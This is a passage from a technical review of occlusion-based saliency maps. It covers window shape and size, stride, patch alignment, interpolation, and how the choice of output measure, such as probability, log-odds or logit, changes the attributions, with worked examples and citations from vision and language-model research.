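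Following boundaries gave mixed results. On ImageNet, it improved the deletion score from 0.280 to 0.175 but worsened the insertion score from 0.847 to 0.792. Across five image collections, boundary-following regions did better on deletion in four, and rectangles did better on insertion in four. MorphoSHAP's own regions had the best insertion score in four collections and the best deletion score in three, but that comparison changes more than the shape of the regions, so we can't tell from it whether following boundaries helps. Prabhakaran and colleagues say their method may work less well when a model relies on fine texture.

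In a user study, 43 participants picked MorphoSHAP's explanation as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials. This is good evidence that people like regions with recognisable shapes. But the study has the same weakness as choosing a window size by eye, because people can't see which regions the model used.

Hiding an object exactly can also leave its outline visible. A dog-shaped window leaves a dog-shaped grey patch, which a network that recognises silhouettes may still classify as a dog. A square patch covering the whole dog hides the outline too. Regions of different sizes are harder to compare, because a larger region can cause a larger drop simply by hiding more.

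### Windows that adapt

Another approach starts with large windows and uses smaller ones only where they seem worthwhile. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) describes such a method for very large images, including microscope slides with billions of pixels. The search begins with 16 windows, each a quarter of the image's width and height. It splits a window into four if the window's effect on the logit, in either direction, is more than a quarter of the largest effect found at that size. It repeats this with the new windows until they are 4 to 8 pixels wide.

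If the search splits at most k windows at any one size and halves the width d times, it needs at most

17 + 4kd

runs of the model. An image 8,192 pixels wide allows eight halvings, so with k = 10 the limit is 337 runs. Covering the same image with 8-pixel windows laid side by side would take more than a million. In tests on photographs of industrial defects and images of tumour tissue, the search averaged between 76 and 435 runs. The method then adds 127 runs with random masks to rank the parts that the search left alone.

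The maps had much more of their positive score inside the annotated areas than ordinary occlusion maps did. On VisA, a collection of industrial photographs, 65% of the positive score fell inside the marked defects, against 24% for ordinary occlusion. On a second collection, Real-IAD, the figures were 90% and 30%. The difference was smaller on tumour images, where the figures were 22% and 12%.

These numbers slightly overstate the adaptive method's advantage. The occlusion maps came from a 7 × 7 grid of windows that didn't overlap, which needs only 50 runs but produces very coarse squares on a large image. Danese and colleagues also give positive scores only to regions that the search has narrowed down, which helps on this measure. Dropping that rule lowered the two industrial figures only to 62% and 87%, while removing the search and keeping the random masks lowered them to 19% and 27%, so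 the search accounts for most of the gain.

Like Krypton's two-stage scan, the search never returns to a region it ruled out with coarse windows, so it can miss duplicated evidence, as Danese and colleagues acknowledge. The strip model suggests a second problem. If a network fails to recognize an object only when most of it is hidden, large windows will find the object, but windows below a certain size will have almost no effect. The search compares each window with the largest effect at its own size, so it will keep splitting whichever window has the largest of these tiny effects, and the finest detail in the map could be noise.

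Other methods keep the window size fixed and restrict where the window goes. In *XAI-CLIP*, Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026) explain a model that outlines organs in medical scans. They use 64-pixel windows at a stride of 32 and skip every window that lies outside an organ region picked out by a second model. They measure the change in the Dice score (how well two outlines overlap) rather than in a class probability. Skipping windows cuts running time by up to 60%, but the method can't detect whether the model depends on anything outside the region, such as a scanner label in the corner. Their 224-pixel images have only 36 window positions, so a complete scan would take little computation anyway.

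### Windows and the patches of a vision transformer

Vision transformers add a complication because they first cut the image into squares. A common version, ViT-B/16, divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 16-pixel window that lines up with this grid removes all of one token's content. If the window moves 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it hides the same number of pixels but covers only a quarter of each of four patches.

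If a classifier divides the image into 16-pixel patches, the window's alignment with the patch grid could put a pattern into the map that has nothing to do with the picture. At a stride of 8, a 16-pixel window alternates between positions that match the grid and positions that straddle it, so the scores might rise and fall every 16 pixels even over a uniform background. Making both the window size and the stride multiples of 16 avoids this, as long as the first window starts at the corner of a patch.

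*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) provides older evidence that alignment matters. It hid randomly chosen squares and measured how often the networks still classified the images correctly. Transformers were significantly more accurate when the size of the squares was a multiple of the model's patch size. They also did well with some grids that didn't match, so alignment was only part of the explanation. The experiment measured accuracy with many squares missing at once and did not produce occlusion maps. If the result carries over to them, an aligned window may cause smaller drops than a misaligned one of similar size.

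Recent work addresses window size only indirectly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a visible 16-pixel patchwork in gradient-based maps of ViT-B/16, with scores often uniform within each patch. Occlusion doesn't have the same built-in limit, since a window can cover half a patch, but its maps will probably still show some trace of the grid. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a bird classifier by hiding parts of the bird, either by removing their tokens or by blanking their pixels. For the smaller of its two transformers, the explanation's ranking of the parts had a correlation of 0.91 with the effect of removing tokens, but only 0.81 with the effect of blanking pixels. For the larger transformer, the correlation with blanking was 0.90. So the way a part is hidden can matter, to a degree that depends on the network.

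Danese and colleagues report consistent results for their adaptive method on two transformers with 16-pixel patches. They compare it with ordinary occlusion, which on a 224-pixel image uses 32-pixel windows at a stride of 32, so the windows fit the patch grid exactly. None of these experiments keeps the window size fixed and changes only the alignment. Comparing a map made with aligned windows to one made with the same windows shifted by 8 pixels would test the effect of alignment with little computation.

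## What does the stride change, and what can it not change?

For a given model, image, class, window and fill, the drop in output, D(t), depends only on t, the pixel under the window's left edge. The stride is the number of pixels between measurements, so a stride of 1 gives every value of D and a stride of 16 gives every sixteenth. A smaller stride doesn't remove the blur that comes from hiding w pixels at once, where w is the window's width.

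"Resolution" is used in two senses here. MathWorks tells users that a smaller stride gives a higher-resolution map, while *PAMI* (2023), which describes a related method that averages over overlapping windows, ties the map's resolution to the window size. The stride sets the spacing of the measurements, and the window size determines how close two features can be before they merge in the map. A smaller stride therefore gives a map with more points, but it doesn't remove the blur caused by the window.

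### One decisive pixel

Suppose a 32-pixel window moves along a strip of 224 pixels, and the output falls by d whenever the window hides pixel 100 and stays the same otherwise. Then D(t) equals d at the 32 positions from t = 69 to t = 100 and zero everywhere else. The map gives each pixel the average drop of the windows that cover it.

At a stride of 1, 32 windows cover each pixel, except near the ends of the strip. The closer a pixel is to pixel 100, the more of its windows hide pixel 100 too. If x₀ is the decisive pixel, the score of pixel i is

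score(i) = d · (1 − |i − x₀| / w)

for pixels less than w away, and zero beyond. This is a triangle with its peak at pixel 100.

At a stride of 16, only the windows covering pixels 81–112 and 97–128 hide pixel 100. The map has three steps, each 16 pixels wide, with values d/2, d and d/2. At a stride of 32, only one window hides the pixel, and the map is a single block of height d.

| Stride | Windows that hide pixel 100 | Pixels with a score above zero | Pixels with the full score d | Window positions on a 224 × 224 image |
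|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 69–131 | 100 | 37,249 |
| 8 | 4 | 73–128 | 97–104 | 625 |
| 16 | 2 | 81–128 | 97–112 | 169 |
| 32 | 1 | 97–128 | 97–128 | 49 |

When the stride s divides the window size w, the marked stretch is 2w − s pixels long and its highest step is s pixels long. A smaller stride therefore locates the decisive pixel more exactly but also marks a wider area around it. On a square image with a 32 × 32 window, the stride-1 map gives a positive score to 63 × 63 = 3,969 pixels because of a single decisive pixel.

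The triangle's slope comes from the window. Pixel 99 has no effect on the model's output, although the rising scores can suggest that the model relies more and more on the image towards pixel 100. At a stride of 1, neighbouring pixels share 31 of their 32 windows, so their scores can differ by at most 1/32 of the range of D. The map would therefore be smooth even if the model's reliance on individual pixels varied sharply from one pixel to the next.

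### Two features under one window

Suppose that pixels 100 and 120 both matter, and that hiding either one lowers the output by 0.3 and hiding both lowers it by 0.6. The stride-1 map is flat at 0.41 from pixel 100 to pixel 120, so the 19 irrelevant pixels in between score as high as the two that matter. The map dips between two such pixels only if they are farther apart than the window's width of 32 pixels.

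A sharper drawing method might still separate those two, because D is higher when the window hides both. In other cases D doesn't contain the information. Suppose the model needs both pixels, so that hiding either or both causes the same drop d. D(t) then equals d from t = 69 to t = 120. A solid bar from pixel 100 to pixel 120, where hiding any part causes the drop d, gives the same D. With this window, no stride or drawing method can distinguish the pair from the bar. An 8-pixel window can, because when it sits between pixels 100 and 120, the output falls for the bar but not for the pair.

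### Where the grid begins

With a stride above 1, the result also depends on where the first window starts. In the example with a stride of 32, the highlighted block covers pixels 97–128 if the first window starts at pixel 1, but pixels 73–104 if the first window starts at pixel 9. Moving the grid 8 pixels to the right moves the block 24 pixels to the left, although the model and the image are the same.

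The grid can also miss a feature that its windows together cover completely. Suppose an object is 20 pixels long and the output falls only if the window hides at least 15 of them. By the formula for marked length in the previous section, the output falls at 23 neighbouring positions of a 32-pixel window. A grid with a stride of 32 misses all 23 positions for 9 of its 32 possible starting points, because the object then straddles two windows and neither hides enough of it. A stride of 16 can't miss the object, because 16 is less than 23.

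If the stride is larger than the window, the window never covers some pixels. With a stride of 48, a 32-pixel window covers only 160 of the 224 pixels on each axis, or 51% of a square image. Captum does not run with such settings.

Programs differ in where they place the first window. Captum aligns it with the first pixel. MATLAB lets the user put either the window's corner or its centre at the corner of the image, and the two options produce grids half a window apart. With MATLAB's default stride of about half a window, the two grids nearly coincide away from the border, but with a stride equal to the window size they are half a stride apart, so the choice can move a highlighted area.

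### The edges of the image

Near the border, fewer windows cover each pixel, which changes the shape of the map even at a stride of 1. If every window must stay inside the strip, only one window covers pixel 1, two cover pixel 2, and so on up to ten for pixel 10. All of these windows hide pixel 10. Moving the decisive pixel from 100 to 10 therefore gives pixels 1 to 10 the full score d, instead of producing a single peak. In two dimensions, one decisive pixel ten rows down and ten columns in produces a solid 10 × 10 square in the corner. A reader could easily mistake this square for evidence that the model relies on the border of the picture.

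If windows can extend past the border, as many of them cover each edge pixel as any other pixel, but those windows hide less of the image. An older version of MONAI centred a 15-pixel window on each pixel in turn, so at the corner of a two-dimensional image the window hid 64 pixels instead of 225. If hiding a small area has little effect on the model's output, an object at the edge may then score lower than it would in the middle.

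### Values that nobody measured

Programs that enlarge a grid of one drop per window have to fill in the pixels between the window centres. With 32-pixel windows at a stride of 32, the grid for the decisive pixel 100 contains a single value of d, for the window centred between pixels 112 and 113, and zeros elsewhere. Linear interpolation draws straight lines from that value down to the zeros on either side, forming a triangle about 64 pixels wide.

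This is the same triangle that a stride of 1 gave with averaging, but its peak is 12.5 pixels too far right. The same is true in two dimensions. A map made from 49 window positions can look as smooth as one made from 37,249, so a reader can't tell by looking at it that its peak could be off by half a window in each direction.

Interpolation can also contradict the measurements. It gives pixel 90 a score of 0.30d, although the only window that hid pixel 90 caused no drop. If the stride is larger than the window, interpolation also gives scores to the pixels in the gaps, which no window hid.

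MATLAB can instead enlarge the grid by repeating the nearest value, or leave it at its original size. Both options look cruder, but they let the reader see how many measurements there were. Later versions of MONAI don't interpolate. The grid pattern that led the project to change its default overlap was ugly, but it showed how coarse the sampling was.

### Choosing a stride

The stride should be a fraction of the window size, though a stride equal to the window is enough for a first look if the map is drawn as blocks. Repeating the scan with the grid shifted by half a window in both directions shows whether the blocks depend on the starting point. On a 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel window, the two scans have 49 + 36 = 85 positions, about half as many as a single scan at a stride of 16.

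Half the window size is a sensible default. In a square image, every pixel away from the border then falls under four windows, so its score no longer depends on one measurement. A stride of a quarter of the window size requires nearly four times as many positions and narrows the highest step from 16 pixels to 8. Below that, the number of positions rises steeply. Going from a stride of 8 to a stride of 1 adds 36,624 positions and can only locate the rises and falls of D to within one pixel instead of eight.

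For more detail, a smaller window is often a better use of computing time than a smaller stride. An 8-pixel window at a stride of 4 has 3,025 positions, less than a tenth as many as a 32-pixel window at a stride of 1, and it can separate features that the larger window merges. This works only if hiding a patch that small is enough to affect the model's output.

The ratio also matters in a sweep over several window sizes. In the earlier sweep with windows of 3, 17 and 65 pixels, strides of 1, 4 and 16 respectively would cut the number of positions from 118,148 to 52,088. Nearly all of the remaining positions would be for the 3-pixel window.

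### What researchers have chosen

No published experiment seems to have varied only the stride of ordinary occlusion and measured how much the maps change. Bansal and colleagues tested window sizes thoroughly but kept the stride at 3 throughout, and they say they didn't use 1 because of the computation it would require.

The closest test of how stride affects occlusion maps is in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019). Their method cuts out a patch, enlarges it and has the model classify it alone, so the model sees only what occlusion would hide. They compared maps made with strides from 1 to 5 by eye and found "almost no effect". They warn that a larger stride can produce a "sawtooth" pattern, and they chose a stride of 5 to save time.

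That result is unsurprising for such a narrow range of strides. With the 20-pixel window Gu and Tresp recommend, increasing the stride from 1 to 5 in ordinary occlusion would shorten the mark around a decisive pixel only from 39 pixels to 35. Their test provides little evidence about strides of half a window or more, which are common defaults.

When proposing MONAI's new default, kavin2003 informally compared different overlaps. They showed a map at 0.9 and noted that 0.99 would come closer to the old stride of 1, but recommended 0.6 because its map looked good for relatively little computation. That is a reasonable way to choose a software default, but it doesn't test whether the maps describe the model any better.

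Recent papers usually state the stride but often give little reason for it. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) explain that they move a 64-sample window 8 samples at a time to get a measurement every 2.5 milliseconds while keeping the number of runs moderate. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* uses a stride of half a window and says the overlap makes transitions smoother, but reports no comparison with other strides. Averaging over overlapping windows smooths any model's map, so smoothness alone is weak support for the choice.

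*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses a 5-pixel window at a stride of 1, without giving a reason for the stride. It then calculates the entropy of each map, which measures how widely the scores are spread, and finds a slight tendency towards higher entropy in shallower networks of the same accuracy. The networks can be compared because they share the same settings, but the entropy values depend on the stride. If a single decisive pixel lies away from the border, a 5-pixel window at a stride of 5 spreads the score evenly over 25 pixels, and the entropy is 3.2 nats. For the same model, a stride of 1 spreads the score over 81 pixels, and the entropy rises to 4.2 nats.

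## What does a drop in class probability measure?

The drop in class probability is the model's probability for a class on the full input minus its probability with a region hidden. It doesn't directly measure how much evidence the region contains, though people often read it that way. The same loss of evidence can cause a large drop or almost none, depending on how confident the model was before the region was hidden. With a softmax output, the probability of one class also changes when hiding the region adds or removes evidence for another.

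### Saturation

With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the margin m, which is the logit of the class we are explaining minus the logit of the other class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Suppose hiding a region lowers the margin by 5. If the margin starts at 10, p falls from 0.99995 to 0.9933, a drop of less than 0.01. If the margin starts at 2, p falls from 0.88 to 0.05. Hiding the region removes the same amount of evidence in both cases, but the drop in p is about 125 times as large when the starting margin is 2.

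The curve flattens towards 0 and 1, so changes in the margin barely show there. Gradient maps suffer from the same kind of saturation. Occlusion escapes it only if hiding the region moves the model off the flat part of the curve, so a map of a very confident prediction can be faint everywhere. (Duplicated evidence can also leave a map blank, for a reason the next section explains.)

Saturation also makes evidence against the predicted class hard to see. At a margin of 3, the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.95. Hiding a region that added 2 to the margin lowers the probability to 0.73, a score of +0.22, while hiding a region that subtracted 2 raises it to 0.99, a score of −0.04. Both regions changed the margin by the same amount, but only the first would stand out on a shared colour scale.

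### Competition between classes

If a model has three classes with logits A = 4, B = 3 and C = 0, then p(A) = 0.72. If hiding a region removes the evidence for B and lowers its logit to 0, p(A) rises to 0.96, although A's logit hasn't changed. The region scores −0.24 for class A, and the map marks it as evidence against A. If hiding a region instead lowers the logits of A and B by 2 each, as might happen if A and B are similar dog breeds and the region shows fur, p(A) falls only to 0.67. The drop is small, even though the model lost a good deal of evidence for A, because B's logit fell by the same amount.

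For small changes, a formula shows both saturation and competition. If d_k is the fall in class k's logit, then

drop in p(A) ≈ p(A) · Σ p(k) · (d_A − d_k)

where the sum runs over the other classes. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability, and evidence that A shares with a rival cancels out. If A already has nearly all the probability, every p(k) in the sum is tiny, and so is the drop. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching result for Grad-CAM: a map made from the softmax probability is a weighted sum of differences between class A's logit map and those of its rivals.

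Competition between classes can put surprising patches into a map. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph that GoogLeNet classifies as a cockatoo. The bird's face counts in favour of "cockatoo", while parts of its body count against it. The network's second choice was "white wolf", and the researchers think those parts of the body probably counted as evidence for the wolf.

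### Three ways to compare two probabilities

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three measures in their 2008 paper. Write p for the class probability with the region visible and q for the probability with it hidden:

- probability difference = p − q
- information difference = log₂ p − log₂ q
- weight of evidence = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q))

The last one is the change in log-odds. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote a book on it in 1950. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before plus the weight of that evidence.

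Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko compare the measures on a Boolean example with two classes. The model is certain of its answer, but making one attribute unknown makes the two classes equally likely. The probability difference is 0.5 for the predicted class. The information difference is 0.92 for that class and −3.17 for the other, and the weight of evidence is 4.09.

A probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, so these figures need a correction. The usual correction replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training cases and K is the number of classes. The published figures fit N = 16 and K = 2, which change 1 to 17/18 and 0 to 1/18 and leave 0.5 unchanged. The information differences are then log₂(17/9) = 0.92 and log₂(1/9) = −3.17. The weight of evidence is the first minus the second, log₂ 17 = 4.09.

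With 1,000 training cases instead of 16, the same example would give a weight of evidence of 9.97. So when a model is completely certain, the score depends mostly on the correction. For a neural network, calculating the log-odds directly from the logits is safer, because a computer rounds a probability like 0.99999999 to 1.

Measuring the drop in log-odds avoids saturation. With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin, apart from the base of the logarithm, so a loss of 5 scores 5 whether the margin started at 10 or at 2. The information difference avoids saturation only near 0, because log p is steep there but flat near 1. In natural logarithms, those two losses score 0.007 and 2.92. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama 2, gives an extreme example. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% increases the logit by 9.22 but the log-probability by only 0.01.

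Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, nevertheless prefer the information difference. They want any sensible measure to find no interaction between two sets of features that are independent of each other within each class. Under their assumptions about the fill, log-probabilities meet this condition, and they report that raw probabilities and log-odds don't. With only two classes, log-odds meet it too, because Bayes' rule makes the contributions of the two sets add. Log-odds fail when "not A" combines several classes with different evidence.

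That lumping is also why log-odds don't repair competition. In a softmax, the log-odds of class A are

z_A − log Σ exp(z_k)

where z is a logit and the sum again runs over the other classes. Lowering B's logit shrinks the sum and raises A's log-odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues object to the contrast itself, since evidence for one disease against 999 others is hard to interpret. They suggest a sequence of narrower contrasts, for example viral against bacterial diseases first, and then one family of viruses against another.

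### Using the logit instead

The logit z_A avoids competition because it doesn't depend on the other classes' logits. The table gives the score for class A under five measures, using natural logarithms and starting each time from the logits A = 4, B = 3 and C = 0.

| What hiding the region does | Logits afterwards (A, B, C) | Probability difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence | Fall in A's logit | Fall in A's lead over B |
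|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers B by 3 | 4, 0, 0 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −2.36 | 0 | −3 |
| Lowers A by 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowers A and B by 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowers all three by 2 | 2, 1, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the weakness of logits. A's logit falls by 2, but every probability stays the same because all the logits fall by the same amount.

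Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) base a general objection on this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the brightness of an image's top left corner to all of a trained classifier's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged for every image, but its logit maps now highlight the corner. They conclude that individual logits "are meaningless on their own". A common test of explanations replaces pixels and measures the change in output, which is the same operation as occlusion. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy in this test, because the change in a logit can reflect how typical the altered image looks rather than how the model tells classes apart.

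Nobody adds corner brightness to a real classifier, but Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* that ordinary training produces some similar shifts. They trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits. For a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial changes, adding a constant to all the logits mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Conversely, brightening or sharpening a photograph shifted the logits together. The relationship was weaker for an ordinary ResNet-152.

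A grey square changes the brightness and sharpness of part of a picture, so part of a logit map could reflect this common shift. Teterwak and colleagues changed whole images and didn't make occlusion maps, so their results don't show how large the effect would be on such a map. The fill can also shift the outputs of audio models, as the section on spectrograms describes.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using probabilities because training compares the softmax output with the correct label, which makes the logits only an intermediate step. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute level of a logit, but it doesn't settle which differences between logits are worth mapping.

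A simple compromise is to subtract the average of all the logits from A's logit. This cancels any shift common to all the classes, and when there are many classes, a change in one rival's logit has little effect. With 1,000 classes, lowering one rival's logit by 3 raises A's centred logit by only 0.003. Evidence that A shares with a few close rivals still counts almost in full.

### Three kinds of elephant

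Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps made before and after the softmax, using AlexNet and a photograph of an elephant. The network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for their logits looked much alike, as expected if the same features identify any kind of elephant. After the softmax, the maps looked quite different, and the ears mattered most for telling the classes apart. The researchers saw the same pattern with breeds of dog.

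Both sets of maps can be right, because they measure different things. The logit maps show what makes the network respond to each kind of elephant, while the softmax maps show why it picked one kind over the other two. A user might conclude from the softmax map alone that the network ignores the trunk, but the logit map alone doesn't show what decided between the three kinds.

When the rival class B is known, the clearest way to answer the second question is to map A's lead over B, z_A − z_B, as in the last column of the table. This difference equals log(p(A)/p(B)). Adding the same amount to both logits leaves it unchanged, and so does changing the logit of a third class.

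### Measures of the whole output

All the measures so far follow one class. Zeiler and Fergus also plotted the most probable class at each position, which takes the other classes into account. This measure is crude, though, because hiding a region can remove most of the evidence for a class and still leave it the most probable.

A divergence compares all the probabilities at once. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

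KL = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k and q_k are class k's probabilities before and after hiding the region. It is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise, so it has no direction. In the example with three classes, it is 0.51 when hiding the region lowers B by 3 and 0.47 when it lowers A by 2. The two regions look about equally important, although one change makes the model surer of A and the other makes it switch to B.

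KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely classes. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that for small changes in the logits, KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes, with each class weighted by its probability. Moving the logits of two improbable classes far apart therefore has almost no effect on KL divergence.

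*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes all of White's moves worse. A method that scores each piece by the fall in the chosen move's expected reward therefore marks the queen as important, as in the bottom row of the table. Comparing the whole set of move preferences can also mislead. Removing a black pawn on c6 improves a different bishop move without affecting the chosen one, so this method marks the pawn as important.

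Puri and colleagues want a score that is high only when the change is specific to the chosen move. They apply softmax to the expected rewards and calculate Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share. That deals with the queen, but Δp would still respond to the pawn, through competition. So they also apply softmax to the other moves alone, measure the KL divergence D between the results with and without the piece, and combine the two:

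K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either one is low.

With expected rewards of 4, 3 and 0 for moves A, B and C, a piece whose removal lowers only A by 2 scores 0.63, while one whose removal lowers both A and B by 2 scores 0.10. The correction for competition can still fail. A piece whose removal raises only B by 2 scores 0.62, nearly the same as one whose removal lowers only A. B already had 95% of the probability not assigned to A, so raising B hardly changes the split between B and C, and D stays close to zero. The formula also works only when Δp is positive, so it can't score evidence against the chosen move.

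Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 72% of puzzles with the new maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from two earlier methods. (The paper's text describes the method that came last as marginally better than no map, but the paper's figures show it was worse.) The study shows that the new maps pick out pieces a player needs to notice. A test of human players can't show whether Stockfish's choice depended on those pieces.

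### When the choice matters

For one image and one class, the probability difference, the information difference and the weight of evidence always rank the windows in the same order, because each increases as q decreases, however many classes there are. The relative score used by Valois and colleagues also gives this order. With two classes, the fall in the margin does too, but the fall in a single logit may not, because it can include a shift common to both logits. Any of these measures except the single logit can therefore be used to find which window matters most to a two-class model.

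When overlapping windows are averaged, probability and log-odds can rank pixels differently. Suppose the model gives the class a probability of 0.999 on the intact image, and two windows cover each pixel. For one pixel, both windows lower the probability to 0.95. For another, one window has no effect and the other lowers the probability to 0.85. The second pixel has the larger average drop in probability (0.075 against 0.049), but the first has the larger average drop in log-odds (3.96 against 2.59). The algorithm of Zintgraf and colleagues averages weights of evidence, while Captum averages whatever the model outputs.

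With more than two classes, logits and probabilities can rank even single windows differently, as the table shows. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared explanations of logits with explanations of probabilities on three datasets, and the relative performance of the methods it tested stayed much the same. The choice between logits and probabilities may therefore matter little when comparing methods, but individual maps could still differ a lot.

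Saturation does the most harm when comparing different images. In the skin study described earlier, the peak drop for dermatofibromas was about 0.015. From a probability of 0.60, a drop of that size lowers the log-odds by 0.06, which is very little evidence, but from 0.9999 it lowers them by 5.0, which is a lot. So a very confident model is another possible reason for a small peak drop. Reporting the intact probability next to each map would help readers recognise such cases.

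### Temperature and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Many networks are overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which class has the highest probability.

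With two classes, temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by T, so the windows keep their order, but with three or more classes the order can change. Suppose hiding one window gives logits of 4, 3 and −2, and hiding another gives 4, 2 and 2. At T = 1, the probability of the first class is 0.73 with the first window hidden and 0.79 with the second hidden, so the first window causes the larger drop. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.58, so the second window causes the larger drop.

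The raw output is enough to show how the model's own probability changes. Calibration matters when people read a drop of 0.3 as "the class became 30 percentage points less likely." That reading requires probabilities that are accurate for images with a piece missing, and networks usually learn from intact images. Blücher and colleagues use temperature scaling for calibration because their measure assumes that the outputs are true probabilities.

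Ordinary temperature scaling may not be enough to calibrate a classifier on partly hidden images. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured the calibration of four image classifiers while hiding varying amounts of each picture. They chose the temperature on intact images, as is normal, and filled the hidden parts with zeros. Temperature scaling raised the vision transformer's worst calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. It helped the other three networks but left substantial errors.

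The ReCalX method uses a separate temperature for each range of the fraction hidden, chosen using images with parts missing. This cut the transformer's worst error to 0.008. It also made the maps more stable. Feature ablation, like occlusion, hides one group of pixels at a time. When the hidden pixels were set to zero, tiny changes to the image altered the feature ablation map 15% to 19% less than before.

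ReCalX would use a single temperature for an occlusion map with small windows. A 32-pixel window hides only 2% of a 224-pixel image, so with ten equal ranges of hidden area, the intact image and all the altered copies fall into the lowest range. With windows that cover more than a tenth of the image, the copies would get a different temperature from the original, and a window that affected none of the logits would still receive a score. At a logit margin of 2, switching from T = 1 to T = 2 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.73 by itself.

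### Sigmoid outputs and regression

With sigmoid outputs, each class's probability depends only on its own logit, though classes can still affect one another earlier in the network, where they share features. The log-odds equal the logit, and a shift common to all logits changes every probability. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) uses this property for class activation maps, which highlight regions using a network's internal features. It keeps the softmax for choosing the class and adds a sigmoid branch for drawing the map. Sigmoid probabilities still saturate, so the logit remains the better choice for comparing images.

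A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a person's age from a brain scan. Blücher and colleagues subtract the prediction with a region hidden from the prediction for the full scan, since the difference is already in meaningful units. If hiding a region changes the estimate from 71 years to 66, the score is 5 years, and a score of 5 years means the same for every scan. But the sign no longer separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it. A score of +5 means the region raised the estimate, which may have moved it towards the person's true age or away from it.

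### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, using a softmax over a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each token is a class, so many classes compete for probability. If "cup" and "glass" fit a sentence equally well, each may have a probability near 0.5. A word in the prompt that rules out "glass" can then nearly double the probability of "cup" without being evidence for "cup" specifically.

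Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, handle this by comparing the prediction with a named alternative. They erase one input token at a time and subtract the drop in the alternative's score from the drop in the predicted token's score. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". The word "dog" supports "barking" over "crying", and "stop" supports it over "walking". Without an alternative, the explanation tends to highlight "from", which mostly determines that a verb ending in "-ing" comes next.

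Yin and Neubig also tested these explanations on sentences where a grammatical rule determines the right word, such as "themselves" after "teenagers". With GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive explanations generally matched the rule better than the ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random scores. This test measures whether the explanations are plausible, but only indirectly whether they are faithful, because the models may not follow the same rule.

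Research on the internal parts of language models gives further evidence that the choice of measure affects the findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the outputs of individual components in GPT-2 as it completed sentences with a name. Earlier work had found two components that push the model away from the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping names, they found only one of the two using the change in probability, but both using the difference between two names' logits. When they corrupted the prompt in a different way, they found both components with either measure. They recommend the logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains why probabilities can miss such components: the softmax gives tokens with average and below-average logits probabilities near zero.

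For a whole answer, the usual score is the log-probability of the text, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Raw probability hardly shows the effect of removing part of the prompt when the answer is long. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 0.005. If removing a document from the prompt lowers each token's probability to 0.8, the total falls by only 0.005, but the log-probability falls by 5.9. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) scores each part of the prompt by how much the answer's log-probability falls when that part is missing. ContextCite, a related method described in *AttriBoT* (2024), uses log-odds, which almost equal the log-probability for a long answer because log(1 − p) is close to zero when p is tiny.

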